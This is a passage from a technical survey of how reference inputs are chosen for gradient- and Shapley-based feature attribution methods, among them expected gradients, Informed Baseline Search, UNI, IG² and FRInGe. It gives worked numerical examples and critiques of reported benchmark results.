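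The estimate also varies because the references differ. If the output is 2*x* and *x* = 3, integrated gradients from a reference of 0 gives exactly 6 with a single step. If the references *x′* are instead drawn at random with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, each draw gives 2(3 − *x′*), which averages 6 but has a standard deviation of 2. The average of 100 draws is typically off by about 0.2, and the average of 10,000 draws by about 0.02.

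This mattered less for Erion and colleagues' purpose, which was to penalise a network during training for explanations that its designers consider unreasonable, such as very different scores for neighbouring pixels. Integrated gradients would have needed dozens or hundreds of extra gradients at every training step. With expected gradients, one draw per training example was enough, because the errors average out over many steps. An explanation of a single prediction has no later steps to average over, and Erion and colleagues used 100 samples for their pictures of individual digits.

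Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, recommend reporting the uncertainty. If a feature's scores against *N* randomly drawn references have the mean $\bar\varphi$ and the standard deviation *s*, an approximate 95% confidence interval is

$$\bar\varphi \pm \frac{1.96\,s}{\sqrt{N}}.$$

They worked with Shapley values and decision-tree models rather than gradients, but the formula holds for any average over independent draws.

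One of their models predicts how many bicycles people will rent in a given hour. For a prediction of 210 rentals, the hour of the day had a score of −10 when computed with 100 references, with an interval from −36 to 15. Using the full test set as references made the interval ten times narrower, from 0.0 to 5.1. By the formula, that takes about a hundred times as many references. The official software for a popular Shapley method nevertheless warns users who supply more than 100 references.

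### What the average can hide

Even an exact average can hide a feature's influence. In the bicycle example, the hour's average score was only about 3, yet the hour had the largest absolute score in over 60% of the comparisons with single references. Presumably the hour raised the prediction compared with quiet hours and lowered it compared with busy ones, so the effects offset each other when averaged.

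Merrick and Taly therefore advise looking at the spread of the scores before trusting the mean, and sorting the references into groups that produce similar scores. They tried this on a model that estimates a person's chance of earning more than $50,000 a year, to explain a surprisingly low estimate for one person. Capital gains had an average score of −0.03 over all references, but −0.70 over a group that made up 4.4% of them, for which the model's average output was 0.99. More than half of the references fell into a group resembling the person, so there was almost no difference in output to explain.

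### Baseline Shapley values

The Shapley value can replace the straight-line path from reference to input. It switches whole features from their reference values to their input values one at a time and averages over all orders. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, call this method baseline Shapley when it uses one reference, and random baseline Shapley when it averages the scores over a distribution of references.

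| | One reference | Average over references |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | Integrated gradients | Expected gradients |
| One feature at a time | Baseline Shapley | Random baseline Shapley |

The methods in the two rows can give different attributions even with the same references. For the output $(x_1 + x_2)^3$ at (5, 1) with the reference (0, 0), the attributions must sum to 216. Integrated gradients gives 180 to $x_1$ and 36 to $x_2$, the same 5:1 ratio as the inputs. With baseline Shapley, $x_1$ adds 125 if it goes first and 215 if it goes second, so it gets the average, 170, and $x_2$ gets the remaining 46.

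For the function min(x₁, x₂) at the input (5, 1), Sundararajan and Najmi report baseline Shapley scores of 2.5 and −1.5, but their own definition again gives the two variables equal scores.

They also relate the rows by dividing each feature's change from its reference value to its input value into *m* small steps, treating each step as a separate player, and computing the Shapley value. As *m* grows, the result approaches integrated gradients. Koenen and Wright write that expected gradients approximates Shapley values. That is true of this continuous version, due to Aumann and Shapley, but not in general of the Shapley value that switches whole features at once.

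Baseline Shapley does not need gradients, so it also works for decision trees. But the number of feature combinations doubles with each additional feature, so it too needs sampling for large inputs.

### GradientSHAP and Deep SHAP

GradientSHAP, one of two methods named after Shapley in widely used software, is essentially expected gradients. The user supplies a set of references, and the software follows the three sampling steps above. The version in Captum, a package for the PyTorch library, can also add Gaussian noise to the input before each draw. The scores then add up to the average output over noisy copies of the input minus the average output over the references.

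Deep SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee proposed in 2017, averages DeepLIFT scores over the references instead, using the Rescale rule for ordinary nonlinear functions. It needs one backward pass per reference and doesn't sample random points on the line between the reference and the input, so the only sampling error comes from the choice of references.

Deep SHAP applies the Shapley value layer by layer and so loses its guarantees. Sundararajan and Najmi illustrate this with the product $x_1x_2x_3$ at (1, 1, 1), with the reference (0, 0, 0). Baseline Shapley and integrated gradients both give each feature one third of the credit. If the network first computes $x_1x_2$ and then multiplies the result by $x_3$, Deep SHAP gives half the credit to $x_3$ and splits the other half equally between $x_1$ and $x_2$. If the network multiplies $x_2$ and $x_3$ first, $x_1$ gets half instead. DeepLIFT's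 attributions depend on the network's internal arrangement in the same way, and averaging over references does not remove this dependence.

### The distribution determines the question

Merrick and Taly interpret every such score as answering a contrastive question: why did the model give this output rather than the outputs it gives for the references? The user should choose references that match the question. For example, to explain why grading software gave an essay a B+, the user would compare it with essays that got an A−, the next grade up, rather than with all essays.

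Their example of a hiring system for a removal company shows how much this matters. The model recommends an applicant only if he is male and good at lifting. Of the applicants, 10% are women who lift poorly, 40% are men who lift poorly, and 50% are men who lift well. If the output is the product of two features that are each 0 or 1, integrated gradients and baseline Shapley give the same explanation for recommending a man who lifts well, whichever reference is used. Averaging over the applicants as references gives the following scores.

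| References | Average output | Score of being male | Score of lifting well |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Rejected applicants | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Women | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Men who lift poorly | 0 | 0 | 1 |

With all applicants as references, being male gets only a tenth of the credit, although the model never recommends a woman. This is because 90% of the references are men, and the feature scores zero against each of them. A single reference gives no credit to a value it shares with the input, so when many references are averaged, the more common a value is among them, the less credit it gets. Someone checking the system for discrimination should use women as references.

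The first row is also an exception to Erion and colleagues' claim that expected gradients preserves symmetry. The model treats the two features identically, and the applicant has the value 1 for both, but their scores differ by a factor of nine. For random baseline Shapley, Sundararajan and Najmi state the missing condition that the distribution must also be symmetric in the two features.

To explain a decision, it is often better to draw references from one class than from all the data. For example, Merrick and Taly explained why a model had rejected a loan application from a high-income applicant whose default risk score was 0.28. The average score was 0.14 for all applications and 0.05 for accepted ones.

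| References | Credit score | Address | Income | Recently opened accounts | Debt-to-income ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applications | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Accepted applications | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.03 |

Recently opened accounts rank first in both rows. But comparing with all applications makes it look as if credit score, income and debt played no part, because many of those applications were also rejected.

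A matched group narrows the question further. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest giving the reference the same values as the applicant for anything the applicant cannot change, such as age. Those features then score zero, and this blind spot is useful here because all the credit goes to features the applicant could change. In medicine, one could similarly compare a patient with healthy people of the same age and sex.

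Some distributions of plausible values are poor choices. Uniform sampling gave capital gains a score of −0.79 in the earnings model, far larger in magnitude than any other feature's score. Capital gains are zero for over 90% of the people in that dataset, including the person in question, but a uniform draw over the whole range almost never gives exactly zero. Drawing each feature separately from real records can also produce combinations of values that appear in no real record. If half the records are (0, 0) and half are (1, 1), the average of $x_1x_2$ is 0.5. Separate draws also produce (0, 1) and (1, 0), which lowers the average to 0.25.

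### Shuffled DNA

For DNA, the references can be shuffled copies of the sequence being explained, as in the simulated experiment by Shrikumar and colleagues. A shuffled copy is a sequence of letters, unlike a reference made of letter frequencies. It contains as many of each letter as the original, so the comparison measures what their order contributes to the output.

Shuffling single letters also changes which letters stand next to each other. The sequence ACAGA contains the pairs AC, CA, AG and GA. A simple shuffle might produce AAACG, which contains the new pairs AA and CG. A stricter shuffle keeps the count of each pair the same and might produce AGACA.

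The difference matters if the network responds to pairs. In vertebrate genomes, C followed by G is generally rare but common near the start of many genes, so a network can use the number of CG pairs as a clue. Shuffling single letters in a sequence with many CG pairs usually reduces their number, and this reduction contributes to the difference in output. A pair-preserving shuffle keeps the number the same in the reference and the input, so the comparison mainly reflects longer patterns, such as the motifs to which proteins bind.

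Averaging over shuffled copies also lowers the scores of common values. If 30% of the letters are A, an A in the original will line up with another A in about 30% of the shuffled copies and get a score of zero against those copies.

### Background events in particle physics

Particle physicists look for rare collisions that involve unknown particles (the signal) among far more frequent collisions that known physics explains (the background). The background is a natural group to compare the signal with. Bardhan, Neeraj and colleagues (2024), in *Constructing sensible baselines for Integrated Gradients*, trained a network with two layers of 128 units to separate signal from background in simulated data. The signal was the production of a pair of hypothetical heavy quarks, and ten known processes made up the background.

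They argue that a vector of zeros is a poor reference for such data because some features cannot be zero, and for an angle between −π and π, zero is one particular direction. They compared the zero vector with 200 background events, about 20 from each process, and averaged the scores over 5,000 signal events. In a third variant, they weighted the processes by how often each occurs in real collisions.

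Bardhan and colleagues tested the rankings by retraining the network on only the highest-ranked features, adding more step by step. Both averaged references gave higher accuracy and sensitivity to the signal than the zero vector until the number of features reached about 15. The weighted average did slightly better than the unweighted one.

The total momentum perpendicular to the beam ranked first with all three references. The physicists also expected the momentum of the electron or muon and the missing energy to matter, but neither was in the top five with the zero vector. The masses of particle jets ranked high with both the zero vector and the unweighted average, although they barely differ between signal and background.

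Retraining shows which features help tell the classes apart, but not necessarily which ones the original network used, because a new network can do well with either of two features that carry similar information. Bardhan and colleagues also ran an ablation test on the original network but found no clear pattern, which they attribute mostly to this overlap between features. The study therefore supports using background events to select features for this task, but it is weaker evidence that the scores describe the network correctly.

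Erion and colleagues' own comparison used synthetic data with correlated features. Expected gradients did better than integrated gradients on 17 of 18 measures, but usually by a small margin, such as 3.73 against 3.67. The measures are all variations on keeping or removing the top features, so the 17 favorable results are not independent confirmations.

### Averaging gradients over a region

Payne, Patrick and Fernandez, in *Visualizing and Generalizing Integrated Attributions*, propose averaging over any set *S* of inputs that the user finds relevant. They define generalised integrated gradients as the average gradient over the set:

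$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim S}\big[\nabla F(x)\big].$$

If the set of reference inputs *S* is a ball around the input being explained, its radius determines how local the explanation is. The variance of the gradients across *S* shows where the model's sensitivity changes, but not whether a feature raised or lowered the output.

They present expected gradients as a special case of the formula, but the formula leaves out the difference between the input and the reference. If the output is 2*x*, the formula gives a score of 2 for every input and every reference set, while expected gradients gives 2 times the difference between *x* and the mean reference. Without that factor, the scores measure average sensitivity, as SmoothGrad does, and generally do not add up to a change in output.

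The local average also did poorly in tests. Payne and colleagues removed pixels from the small photographs in CIFAR-10 and measured how well the pixels' scores correlated with the change in a network's output. The correlation was 0.048 for integrated gradients, and 0.022 and 0.018 for the local average with a small and a large radius. Slight changes to a photograph also altered the local average about nine times as much as they altered integrated gradients. The researchers used only 100 random points for each explanation, so sampling error may explain part of that instability.

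### Averaging references along the path

*Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues, 2026) draws its references from the straight line between an ordinary reference *x′* and the input *x*. The method picks a random position *s* between 0 and 1, uses the point *x′* + *s*(*x* − *x′*) as the new reference, and averages the integrated gradients scores over many values of *s*.

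This average does not require any random draws. Integrated gradients from position *s* covers only the part of the line between *s* and 1. A slope at position α therefore counts for those references that lie before α. If *G*(α) is the probability that *s* is at most α, the average is

$$\mathrm{PSIG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 G(\alpha)\,\frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha .$$

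The method is thus integrated gradients with a weight on each gradient. If every position is equally likely, the weight is α. The calculation takes as much computation as ordinary integrated gradients, and it converges faster with evenly spaced points than with random references.

The price is completeness with respect to the original reference. The scores now add up to

$$F(x) - \mathbb{E}_s\big[F(x' + s(x - x'))\big],$$

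the output at the input minus the average output along the line. They miss the full change in output by the difference between that average and *F*(*x′*). With equally likely positions and a reference of zero, the familiar examples come out as follows.

| Output and input | Integrated gradients | Path-sampled version |
|---|---|---|
| 2*x* at *x* = 3 | 6 | 3 |
| $x_1x_2$ at (2, 3) | 3 and 3 | 2 and 2 |
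| 1 − ReLU(1 − *x*) at *x* = 2 | 1 | 0.25 |

The loss is greatest in the saturated example because the weights are smallest near the reference, where the output rises, and largest near the input, where it is flat. The same would happen in large image networks. In Inception-v3, 90% of the rise came in the first 28% of the line. If the output rose at a constant rate on each side of that point, the path-sampled scores would add up to only about a fifth of the change. They would also put the most weight on the stretch with the noisier scores.

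Kamalov and colleagues argue that the weighting makes explanations more stable. If noise in the gradients is independent from point to point and all positions are equally likely, the weighting reduces the variance of each score to a third. They confirmed this on three functions of three variables with artificial noise, but did not test a neural network.

The reduction in variance is less useful than it sounds because the scores shrink too. In a linear model, every score is half as large, and halving the ordinary scores would reduce their variance to a quarter. Relative to the size of the scores, the typical error from noise is about 15% larger than with ordinary integrated gradients.

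## References optimised to leave the model undecided

Black images, blurred copies and samples of other records are all chosen without using the model, so the user can check the model's output at such a reference only afterwards. Another approach treats information as absent when the model favours no class, and searches for an input that produces this result.

### Absence defined by the output

With two classes, the inputs that leave a model undecided form its decision boundary, where each class gets a probability of one half. With more classes, a tie for first place also puts an input on a boundary, as with the probabilities 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. A stricter requirement is that all *C* classes get the same probability, 1/*C*. This prediction has the maximum entropy, where entropy measures how evenly the probabilities $p_c$ are spread:

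$$H(p) = -\sum_{c} p_c \log p_c .$$

Izzo, Lipani and colleagues proposed a neutral reference in 2020. Morasso and colleagues write that the method assumes a neutral output value and inverts a single-layer network to find an input that produces that value, and they object that it is limited to such networks. Izzo and colleagues compared this reference with zero and with the maximum-distance reference, on synthetic data and a credit-card dataset. The case for maximum entropy comes from a 2023 paper by Hanxiao Tan, which *FRInGe* credits with the idea that "no information" should mean an evenly spread prediction.

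Requiring the model to be undecided at the reference fixes the total that the scores must add up to, but many different references can meet this requirement. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and equal probabilities for 1,000 classes impose only 999 conditions on them.

An example with two features, *a* and *b*, shows the effect of this freedom. Suppose the model's score for a class is 2*a* − *b*, and the model is undecided when the score is zero. At the input (3, 1), the score is 5. Each of the following references is exactly neutral.

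| Reference | Score at reference | Attribution of *a* | Attribution of *b* |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 6 | −1 |
| (0.5, 1) | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| (1, 2) | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| (3, 6) | 0 | 0 | 5 |

With (0, 0) as the reference, *b* counts against the class, because raising *b* from 0 to 1 lowers the score. With (1, 2), *b* counts in favour, because lowering it from 2 to 1 raises the score. The model is linear, so neither saturation nor a badly behaved path can explain the difference. Choosing between the two references therefore requires a criterion other than neutrality.

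### Informed Baseline Search

Morasso and colleagues require the optimal reference to be on the decision boundary and add two conditions. It must also lie within the distribution of the data and be the closest such point to the input. In the example, that point is (1, 2) if the data extend that far.

They want the closest boundary point partly because a line from a more distant one may cross the boundary again on its way to the input, mixing the gradients from the second crossing with those from the first. A line from the closest point can't cross again, since any other crossing would be closer still to the input. They also expect the closest point to produce only positive scores, which they regard as easier to interpret than a mixture of signs.

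Their algorithm, Informed Baseline Search, finds boundary points for a two-class model as follows:

1. Start at a data point and compute the model's probability for class 1.
2. Draw a random training example from the class that the model currently does not favour.
3. Move towards that example by a fraction of the distance equal to the gap between the probability and 0.5. At a probability of 0.9, the move covers 40% of the distance.
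4. Repeat until the probability is 0.5, within a chosen tolerance.

A shrinking factor can make later moves smaller to prevent endless loops. Morasso and colleagues prove that without this factor, the moves vanish only on the boundary. With strong shrinking, however, the moves could die out before the search reaches the boundary. Repeating the search gives several boundary points, and the user picks the one closest to the input.

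Moving towards training examples keeps the search among the data in a loose sense, since every point it visits is a weighted average of real examples. Averaging two sets of measurements may give a plausible record, but averaging two photographs gives an image that looks like a double exposure.

Morasso and colleagues tested the search only on synthetic data: two datasets with two features, one with three, and 2,500 simulated brain images with 5,290 features, of which 53 carried information about the class. Their networks classified between 97.9% and 99.5% of the examples correctly. On the two-feature datasets, the search found the same boundary as SplineCAM, a method that computes it exactly. For the larger datasets, they used DeepView, which draws the boundary after compressing the data to two dimensions, and the points the search found were in the region between the classes. This is good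 evidence that the search finds the boundary. To assess the attributions, they compared individual examples, in which the optimal reference gave only positive scores and a distant or random one gave both signs.

### What the nearest point does to the signs

In a linear model, the positive signs follow from geometry and say nothing about the input. Let the score be $F(x) = w\cdot x + c$, with $F(x) > 0$ for the class under explanation. The nearest point at which the score is zero lies straight back along the coefficients:

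$$x' = x - \frac{F(x)}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\, w .$$

The attribution of feature *i* is its coefficient times its difference from reference, so

$$w_i\,(x_i - x'_i) = F(x)\,\frac{w_i^2}{\lVert w\rVert^2} .$$

A square cannot be negative, so no feature can count against the prediction. The shares are also the same for every input. With the score 2*a* − *b*, *a* always gets 80% and *b* gets 20%. The inputs (3, 1) and (10, 15) both have a score of 5, so they get the same attributions, 4 and 1, although *b* is fifteen times larger in the second. With the reference (0, 0), the second input would get attributions of 20 and −15.

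The sign of these scores cannot show whether increasing a feature pushes the input towards a class. Morasso and colleagues want to use it for this, for instance with the volume of the hippocampus, a brain region, in a model that separates healthy people from Alzheimer's patients. In the earlier example, *b* has a score of +1 even though raising *b* lowers the output. Only the average gradient, which is −1, shows the direction. Morasso and colleagues do advise users to examine the gradient and the difference from reference separately, but users who do this learn nothing more from the sign of the product.

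In nonlinear models, even the nearest point does not guarantee positive attribution scores. Multiplying the score in the example by 1 + (*b* − 1)², which is never below 1, leaves the boundary unchanged. The nearest point to (3, 1) is still (1, 2), the output at (3, 1) is still 5, and the line between the two points does not cross the boundary again. But integrated gradients now gives 5.33 to *a* and −0.33 to *b*. At the boundary, each feature's gradient has the same sign as its difference from the reference, but the gradient for *b* changes sign further along the line.

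Which boundary point is nearest also depends on the features' units. If someone records *b* in units a tenth as large, its value becomes 10 and its coefficient −0.1, and the model's predictions stay the same. The nearest-boundary scores, however, change from 4 and 1 to 4.99 and 0.01. With an all-zero reference, the scores would remain 6 and −1. Standardising the features fixes one set of units, but standardising is still the user's choice.

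### Unlearning one input

Choi, Duplessis and Belongie (2024), in *Unlearning-based Neural Interpretations*, derive the reference from what the model has learned. Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had not learned from a particular example. Their method, UNI, roughly unlearns the input being explained. It then looks for a nearby input that produces the same response in the original model as the input being explained produces in the altered one, and uses this nearby input as the reference.

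It starts by changing the network's weights θ. Training lowers a loss *L*, which measures how badly the network predicts the correct label. UNI takes one step in the direction that raises the loss for this input fastest:

$$\hat\theta = \theta + \eta\,\frac{\nabla_\theta L}{\lVert\nabla_\theta L\rVert} .$$

The step has length η = 1. The changed network is less confident about the input. UNI then returns to the original weights and searches for a perturbation δ of the input that makes the original network's output match the changed network's output. It minimises

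$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(F(x;\hat\theta)\,\big\Vert\,F(x+\delta;\theta)\big),$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The search takes ten steps down the gradient. After each one, it rescales δ to a fixed length ε = 0.25. The reference is *x* + δ, and the last stage is ordinary integrated gradients with 15 points and the original weights.

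A model with one feature illustrates the stages. Let the probability of the class be the sigmoid of 2*x*, and let *x* = 1, so the probability is 0.88. Unlearning reduces the weight from 2 to 1 and the probability to 0.73. The original model gives 0.73 at *x* = 0.5, so that would be the matching reference. But the search has a fixed length and stops at *x* = 0.75, where the probability is 0.82, so the score of *x* is only 0.06. The method therefore lowers the probability without requiring it to reach 0.5, where the model would be undecided.

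Choi and colleagues match the probabilities of all classes because many different inputs can give one class the right probability. In their illustration, a model of three bell-shaped clusters has four such points on the line they examine. The distance limit leaves the two closest, and comparing the other classes' outputs identifies the better one.

The distance limit also reduces numerical error. For a smooth model, the bound on the error of the sum shrinks with the square of the distance between reference and input, which is why so few points suffice. But a nearby reference can lie on the same flat stretch of the model's output as the input, and a saturated feature then scores zero.

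### How UNI did in tests

Choi and colleagues first tried to expose the biases of fixed references with ImageNet-C, a set of artificially corrupted photographs. They paired each reference with corruptions that resemble it. On photographs with altered brightness or saturation, integrated gradients with a black reference missed dark parts such as a boat's hull and the top of a boot. On blurred photographs, a blurred reference failed to pick out meaningful features. On noisy photographs, a noisy reference gave erratic scores to neighbouring pixels of the same object. They illustrate these biases with example pictures but do not measure how common the biases are.

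The numerical tests used six networks. The table shows UNI's result followed by that of integrated gradients.

| Network | Rising confidence | MuFidelity | Insertion | Stability under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.97 / 0.69 | 0.12 / 0.06 | 0.64 / 0.26 | 0.27 / 0.09 |
| EfficientNet-v2-s | 0.95 / 0.28 | 0.06 / 0.05 | 0.64 / 0.38 | 0.30 / 0.01 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 0.99 / 0.76 | 0.16 / 0.11 | 0.63 / 0.21 | 0.29 / 0.01 |
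| VGG-16 | 0.94 / 0.69 | 0.18 / 0.08 | 0.56 / 0.37 | 0.29 / 0.14 |
| ViT-B-16 | 0.89 / 0.71 | 0.15 / 0.10 | 0.71 / 0.32 | 0.32 / 0.02 |
| Swin-Tiny | 0.97 / 0.88 | 0.13 / 0.09 | 0.68 / 0.28 | 0.27 / 0.09 |

The first column is a rank correlation that measures whether confidence rises steadily from the reference to the input, and it equals 1 if confidence never falls along the path. UNI's high values follow largely from its design, because the search picks a reference with lower confidence, and a smooth function is almost a straight line over a very short distance. A steady rise makes the integral easier to compute, but it doesn't show that the right pixels get the high scores.

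MuFidelity tests the scores more directly. It replaces random sets containing a quarter of the pixels and correlates each set's total score with the change in output. UNI did best on all the networks except ConvNeXt-Tiny, where Guided Integrated Gradients, which chooses its path from the gradients, reached 0.18. On EfficientNet, UNI tied with another method after rounding. All the correlations are weak, however, and Choi and colleagues averaged their absolute values, so even meaningless scores would produce a positive average, of about 0.08 if each correlation came from 100 random sets.

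UNI's strongest result is on the insertion test, which adds pixels to an uninformative image, starting with the highest-ranked, and gives a higher score the faster the model's confidence rises. UNI scored higher than all six rival methods on every network tested, and beat integrated gradients by a wide margin.

For the last column, Choi and colleagues changed each image slightly to distort its explanation while keeping the predicted label. They correlated the pixel rankings from before and after the change. UNI's rankings changed less than the other methods', though a correlation of about 0.3 still means the attack rearranged most of the explanation. For all five methods, the published results for ResNet-18 are identical to those for Swin-Tiny, both here and in a second measure of stability, so one set is presumably a copying error.

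### IG²: moving towards another class

Zhuo and Ge (2024), in *IG²*, continue past the boundary. They choose a real example of another class and change the input until the network's internal representation of it resembles that of the example. The representation is the list of activations in the layer before the output. If $\tilde f$ computes it and $x^r$ is the example, the search minimises

$$\lVert \tilde f(x+\delta) - \tilde f(x^r)\rVert^2 .$$

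The method takes gradient steps of a fixed size. The points it visits form the path, and the last point is the reference. Like any path method, it then adds up gradient times change along the path. Zhuo and Ge average the result over several examples. Because the reference moves towards another class, it is not neutral, and the attribution addresses why the model chose the original class instead of the other one.

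On ImageNet, Zhuo and Ge found that examples from classes the model considered likely gave cleaner but less complete explanations than examples from unrelated classes. They recommend using the likely classes for photographs with distracting objects. In a photograph of a saxophone in a player's hands, such examples reduced the attribution given to the player.

An experiment on wafer maps, which show defective areas on silicon discs, separates the effect of the reference from that of the path. The annotation score measures agreement with areas experts marked, and the insertion score measures how quickly adding the highest-ranked pixels restores the prediction.

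| Path | Reference | Annotation score | Insertion score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | Black | 0.732 | 0.829 |
| Straight line | Training data | 0.810 | 0.777 |
| Straight line | Optimised | 0.845 | 0.842 |
| Search path | Optimised | 0.849 | 0.898 |

Almost all the improvement in agreement with the experts came from the reference, while most of the improvement in the insertion score came from the path. On ImageNet, Zhuo and Ge report an insertion score of 0.656 for the complete method, compared with 0.476 for integrated gradients with a black reference and 0.557 for expected gradients.

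### FRInGe: a reference among predictions

FRInGe (Fisher–Rao Integrated Gradients, May 2026) uses a completely undecided prediction as its reference, with each of the *C* classes given probability 1/*C*. The method computes a path from the model's actual prediction to this reference, then searches for inputs that produce the predictions along the path.

To plan the route, it takes the square root of each probability. Since the probabilities add up to 1, the squares of these roots do too, so every prediction becomes a point on a sphere of radius 1. The route is the shortest arc between the two points. If θ is the angle between them, $p_0$ the actual prediction and $q^*$ the uniform one, the points on the arc are

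$$s(\alpha) = \frac{\sin((1-\alpha)\theta)}{\sin\theta}\sqrt{p_0} + \frac{\sin(\alpha\theta)}{\sin\theta}\sqrt{q^*} .$$

Fisher-Rao geometry measures distance by how distinguishable two predictions are. It represents each prediction by the square roots of its probabilities, so squaring the entries recovers the probabilities. The halfway point between a two-class prediction of 0.9 and 0.1 and an even split is 0.72 and 0.28, compared with 0.7 and 0.3 on a straight line.

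The method then moves the input in small steps, limiting how much the prediction and the image can change in each one. It aims each step at the next prediction on the route, taking into account how strongly the model's prediction reacts to changes in different directions. Two penalties favour smooth changes and smooth images. Finally, the method adds up the gradients along the path it actually took.

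The endpoint that the method reaches can differ considerably from the planned one. On ResNet-50, even without the limit on image changes, the final prediction was on average 2.4 units of Kullback–Leibler divergence from the uniform one, roughly as far as a prediction spread evenly over 88 of the 1,000 classes. The limit tends to widen this gap. Completeness holds for the endpoint reached, to within the error of the numerical sum. That error averaged 1% of the change in output on ResNet-18 and 42% on ResNet-50.

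*FRInGe* compares the method with ten others on about a thousand ImageNet photographs. The method's clearest success is on a version of the insertion test that also checks whether the share of attribution restored so far matches the share of confidence regained. FRInGe had the highest average on five of six networks, for example 0.597 on ResNet-18, against 0.443 for integrated gradients and 0.577 for Blur Integrated Gradients. The paper's tuning used some of the test photographs, which may have raised FRInGe's scores.

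The ordinary insertion test gives a different order. The table includes a version of FRInGe without the smoothness penalties.

| Network | Integrated gradients | IG² | FRInGe, no smoothing | FRInGe | Blur Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.415 | 0.369 | 0.347 | 0.492 | 0.563 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.481 | 0.424 | 0.403 | 0.581 | 0.621 |
| ResNet-101 | 0.570 | 0.505 | 0.488 | 0.641 | 0.694 |
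| ResNet-152 | 0.587 | 0.539 | 0.519 | 0.681 | 0.704 |
| Inception-v3 | 0.647 | 0.596 | 0.557 | 0.709 | 0.758 |
| VGG-19 | 0.450 | 0.419 | 0.382 | 0.503 | 0.567 |

Without smoothing, aiming for the neutral prediction did worse than plain integrated gradients on every network, so the advantage seems to come from the penalties rather than the neutral endpoint. The test starts from a blurred image, which may help Blur Integrated Gradients and may also help FRInGe, because it favours smooth images.

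IG² also scores below integrated gradients on all six networks, the reverse of what Zhuo and Ge reported. Both papers tested Inception-v3, so the network alone does not explain the reversal. The papers selected their photographs differently and may have configured IG² differently. IG²'s advantage does not hold in every set-up, but given these differences, the later result does not refute the earlier one.

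FRInGe is slow, taking between 44 and 319 seconds per photograph on a high-end graphics processor, compared with 2 to 15 seconds for integrated gradients with 300 points. A variant that needs less computation, FRInGe-B, tracks only the probability of the explained class against all the others combined. It scored better than the full method on ordinary insertion for five of the six networks.

### Multiplying the slope by itself

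All four methods find a reference by searching for changes to the input that alter the model's response. In the linear example, where the score is 2*a* − *b* and the other class's score is fixed at zero, UNI moves the input along the coefficients (2, −1) because that direction changes the output fastest. FRInGe does the same without its smoothness penalties, as does IG² if the score itself serves as the representation. The differences from the reference are then proportional to the coefficients. As a side effect, multiplying by the coefficients again gives *a* four times the credit of *b* for every input, just as the nearest boundary point does.

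Zhuo and Ge describe their method as the multiplication of two gradients. In a deep network the gradients vary from input to input, so the explanations vary too. But the scores still favour the features to which the model is most sensitive over those whose actual values contributed most. A feature with a large value and a modest gradient can dominate a prediction and still receive a low score.

### Adversarial artefacts

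Sundararajan and colleagues warned in 2017 that a slight change to a photograph can give it a near-zero output. The changed photograph is an adversarial example, an input with a small, deliberate change that makes the model give a wrong output. The warning applies especially to optimised references, because a search for a neutral output can easily find such an example.

A large linear model shows why. Suppose an image has 150,528 values between 0 and 1, each with a coefficient of 0.01 or −0.01, and the score is 5. The nearest neutral image changes each value by only 5/1,505, or 0.0033. This is less than one step on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels, so the neutral reference looks exactly like the original image and still contains everything it was supposed to leave out.

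This makes the conditions in Informed Baseline Search conflict. In two dimensions, the nearest boundary point can easily lie among the data, but for photographs it is likely to be an adversarial example, which the requirement to stay within the data distribution has to exclude. The search helps by moving towards real examples, but its tests on simulated data give little idea of how well this would work on photographs.

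UNI has the least protection against producing an adversarial example as its reference. It searches by projected gradient descent, a standard way to produce such examples, and the fixed length keeps the result close to the input. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of length 0.25 spread evenly over a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels alters each value by about a sixth of one brightness step. The change could be larger in a few places, but it could not remove a visible object. Choi and colleagues say that their references can erase or hide the important features, but at these settings that can be true only of what the network responds to. They see it as a strength that the reference reflects the model's own biases and no outside assumption about colour or texture. That is a fair defence if the user wants to know which small changes would weaken the prediction, but the reference still contains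 the object.

Zhuo and Ge reject minimal adversarial changes as references because they are usually unrealistic. They say IG² avoids this problem by moving towards a real example of another class and staying near the data. Yet they acknowledge that their optimisation follows the same procedure as an adversarial attack, except that it doesn't confine the result to a small neighbourhood of the input. Allowing larger changes doesn't make them realistic. Matching the activations in one layer is a stronger requirement than matching the output, but very different images can still share those activations.

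The experiments in *FRInGe* come closest to testing the objection. In one example on ResNet-18, a simplified version without the Fisher–Rao geometry or smoothing made the prediction much less certain while barely changing the image visibly. Both the changes and the explanation were speckled, and adding the geometry alone did not remove the speckles. With both smoothness penalties, the changes became concentrated on parts of the object as the prediction became less certain. This is a single image, but smoothing also improved the scores on all six networks, which is consistent with the example.

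The smoothness penalties that provide this protection require a choice of how smooth the changes should be, and the tests showed that the results are sensitive to this setting. The method removed the need to choose what an absent feature looks like, but the penalties bring back part of that choice, much as a blurred reference does. They also favour smooth images, which may not be realistic. Generated counterfactuals address realism more directly by restricting the search to inputs that a model of the data can produce.

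## Generated counterfactuals and filled-in inputs as references

A counterfactual is a realistic version of the input that belongs to another class, such as the same patient's scan without the disease. A generative model learns from examples to produce new data that resemble them, so searching for a counterfactual only among its outputs leaves less room for adversarial examples. Goldwasser and Hooker (2025), in *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks*, compare their version of this search to an adversarial attack on a compact representation of the image.

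### How a generator produces a reference

A variational autoencoder (VAE) is a pair of networks: an encoder compresses an image into a short code, and a decoder rebuilds the image from the code. Geiger, Wagner and colleagues use one in *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, a study of medical images. They encode a diseased image as *z* and then change *z* step by step to lower the loss

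$$L\big(C(D(z)),\ \text{healthy}\big),$$

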